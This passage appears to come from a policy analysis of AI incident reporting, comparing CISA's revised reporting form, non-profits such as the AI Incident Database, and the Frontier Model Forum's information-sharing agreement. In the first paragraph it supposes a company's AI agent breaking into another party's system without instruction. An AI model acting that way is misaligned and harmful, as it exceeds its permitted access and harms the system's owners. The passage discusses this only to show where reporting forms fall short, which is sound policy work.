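Federated collection needs a common format and someone responsible for comparing the results. The 48 cyber rules show roughly what federated collection looks like without an agreed form. CISA's revised form, released in November 2026, is meant to help analysts connect events that would otherwise look separate. According to Mascellino, its questions cover malicious software, deception of staff, hacking methods and insider threats. None of these clearly fits a case where a company's own AI agent breaks into someone else's system without being told to. Agencies that adopted the form for AI would have to add a question about such cases.

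A non-profit is the easiest of the three to trust with criticism of both companies and governments. The OECD built its reporting framework partly on the work of one such project, the AI Incident Database. But a non-profit cannot make a developer hand over a transcript. If it promised confidentiality to attract reports from engineers, it would need legal protection from subpoenas and the security that CISA struggled to provide.

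Developers can exchange technical details much faster than a government can write a rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs such an exchange. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to or manipulation of frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

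The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it would leave out a biased recruitment tool. It might have covered OpenAI's message board as a safety flaw if OpenAI had recognised it as one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn one another. Services Australia would not have been part of the exchange because it does not develop AI models.
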